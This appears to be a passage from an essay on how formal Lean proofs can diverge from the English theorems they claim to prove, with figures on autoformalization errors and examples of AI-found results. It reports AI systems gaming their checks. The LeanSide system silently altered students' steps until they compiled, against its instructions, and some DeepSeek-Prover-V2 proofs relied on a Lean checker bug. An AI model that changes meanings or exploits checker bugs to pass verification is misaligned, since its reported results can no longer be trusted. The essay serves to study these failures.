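  1 < n ∧ ∀ k, k ∣ n → k = 1 ∨ k = n
```

A number *n* is prime if it is greater than 1 and its only divisors are 1 and *n*. Proving from this definition that every number above 1 has a prime factor takes some thought. One way is to take the number's smallest divisor above 1 and show that it must be prime.

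Now suppose the author forgets the condition `1 < n`. Then 1 counts as prime, because its only divisor is 1 itself. Since 1 also divides every number, the proof can give 1 as the prime factor every time, and Lean will accept it. Each step is correct and the English theorem is true, but the code doesn't prove that theorem.

Other mistakes make a statement harder to prove, or impossible. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers, that uses Lean's natural numbers. These include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any attempt to prove it. People therefore tend to discover a mistake that makes a theorem false when a proof fails, but they can miss one that makes the theorem easier to prove.

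Lean's conventions for arithmetic add to the risk. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0 in Lean's natural numbers. They audited five collections of problems for testing AI provers. In an earlier version of one problem, *N* was meant to be the smallest period of a repeating pattern, so the formal statement assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 trivially counts as a period, so no positive *N* could satisfy this assumption. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem could be proved easily without solving the problem.

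A reader can check some formal statements quickly. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

Other statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in 2026, the definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate ones. It argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one in Fermat's theorem, but not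 against mistakes that make it easier to prove, like the one in the definition of a prime.

### How often the meaning changes

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate mathematics into a formal language. Several groups have measured how often the translation compiles but means something different from the original. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared formal statements with the 20 research papers they came from. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study, and *Lean-GAP* (2026) quotes a figure from an earlier benchmark, FormalMATH. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed an AI agent's translations that had compiled but failed an automatic test of meaning.

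| Source of the figure | What the researchers counted | Share with the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Lean* | 494 items from research papers | 4.3% |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | Formalizations of graduate-level analysis | 19% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | Statements translated by an agent | 23.8% |
| FormalMATH | Statements that compiled | 60.7% |

The studies used different systems and different mathematics, so the range doesn't show a trend. The highest figure also counts rejections at a checking stage, and such checks are sometimes wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, two language models judged whether each translation was faithful. They rejected a further 5.7% of the agent's statements, which human reviewers did not confirm as errors. For two of the other systems, a later review found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejected translations. But even the lowest figure in the table is a reason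 not to treat compilation as proof of the English claim, because all 21 faulty items in *Paper2Lean* were in code that Lean had accepted with no gaps.

Human review doesn't remove every fault either. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind and outside contributors maintain. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet the project has corrected 291 faulty formalizations.

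One of its safeguards is to prove simple facts about each new definition. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime, for example, would expose the missing condition in the definition above. Another is to run AI provers on the collection regularly. When a prover unexpectedly proves or disproves a statement, it is usually because the statement was written incorrectly.

### Novel answers and unconstrained answers

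If the formal statement is right, a proof that Lean accepts can show that a model has produced something new and true. By July 2026, for example, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. A Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves the formal version of the conjecture in *Formal Conjectures*. That version was written before the counterexample was found, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

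*Erdos90*, by plby, contains a Lean proof of OpenAI's counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that an AI system called Aristotle solved in January 2026, with no earlier solution in the literature. At first it wasn't clear that Aristotle had proved the version Erdős intended. A day later, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to the version that participants in an online forum had agreed on.

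These models could not have copied their answers from the training data, so a model can go beyond its data without producing a falsehood. A new theorem is missing from the data, just as an obscure person's birthday is, but the axioms and the rules of logic determine whether a proof of it is valid. The new proofs therefore refute the gap-filling account if every question outside the training data counts as a gap, but not if a gap is only a question whose answer isn't determined by anything the model has.

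However, that narrower version can't explain the withdrawn papers, because the model wrote the wrong sign even though the rules of algebra determined the right one. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is the same kind of failure.

### Acceptance and generation

Lean can reject an invalid proof, but checking a finished proof doesn't change the probabilities with which a model writes the next one. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize the theory of machine learning, three target statements were false because they had been formalized incorrectly, and they survived several rounds in which the AI judged its own work. Lean kept them from passing as theorems, but its rejections didn't lead the agent to question the statements. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in place of the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. Only a human, who constructed counterexamples, realized that the statements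 were wrong.

Lean's rejections can be more useful when software returns the error messages to the model and lets it try again. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize almost all of the paper. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired both arguments.

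But a model can also respond to an error message by changing the meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out an operation needed to make two matrices fit together. The faithful translation couldn't compile, so the system revised it until it did, silently correcting the student despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Similarly, in *Beyond Compilation*, Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the improvement failed the test of meaning.

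Both the gap-filling and incentive accounts can explain this. Lean checks whether the code compiles but not whether it is a faithful translation, so errors of meaning remain possible. The system also keeps trying until the code compiles, which favors a translation that compiles over a faithful one.

If developers train a model by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, the checker influences how the model generates, but the model may then learn to exploit bugs in the checking software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success although the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

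Accepted proofs also reveal little about how often a model invents faulty ones. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. As Leech and colleagues point out, the company published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many false proofs the model wrote for the other problems, or how often it reported that it had no proof.
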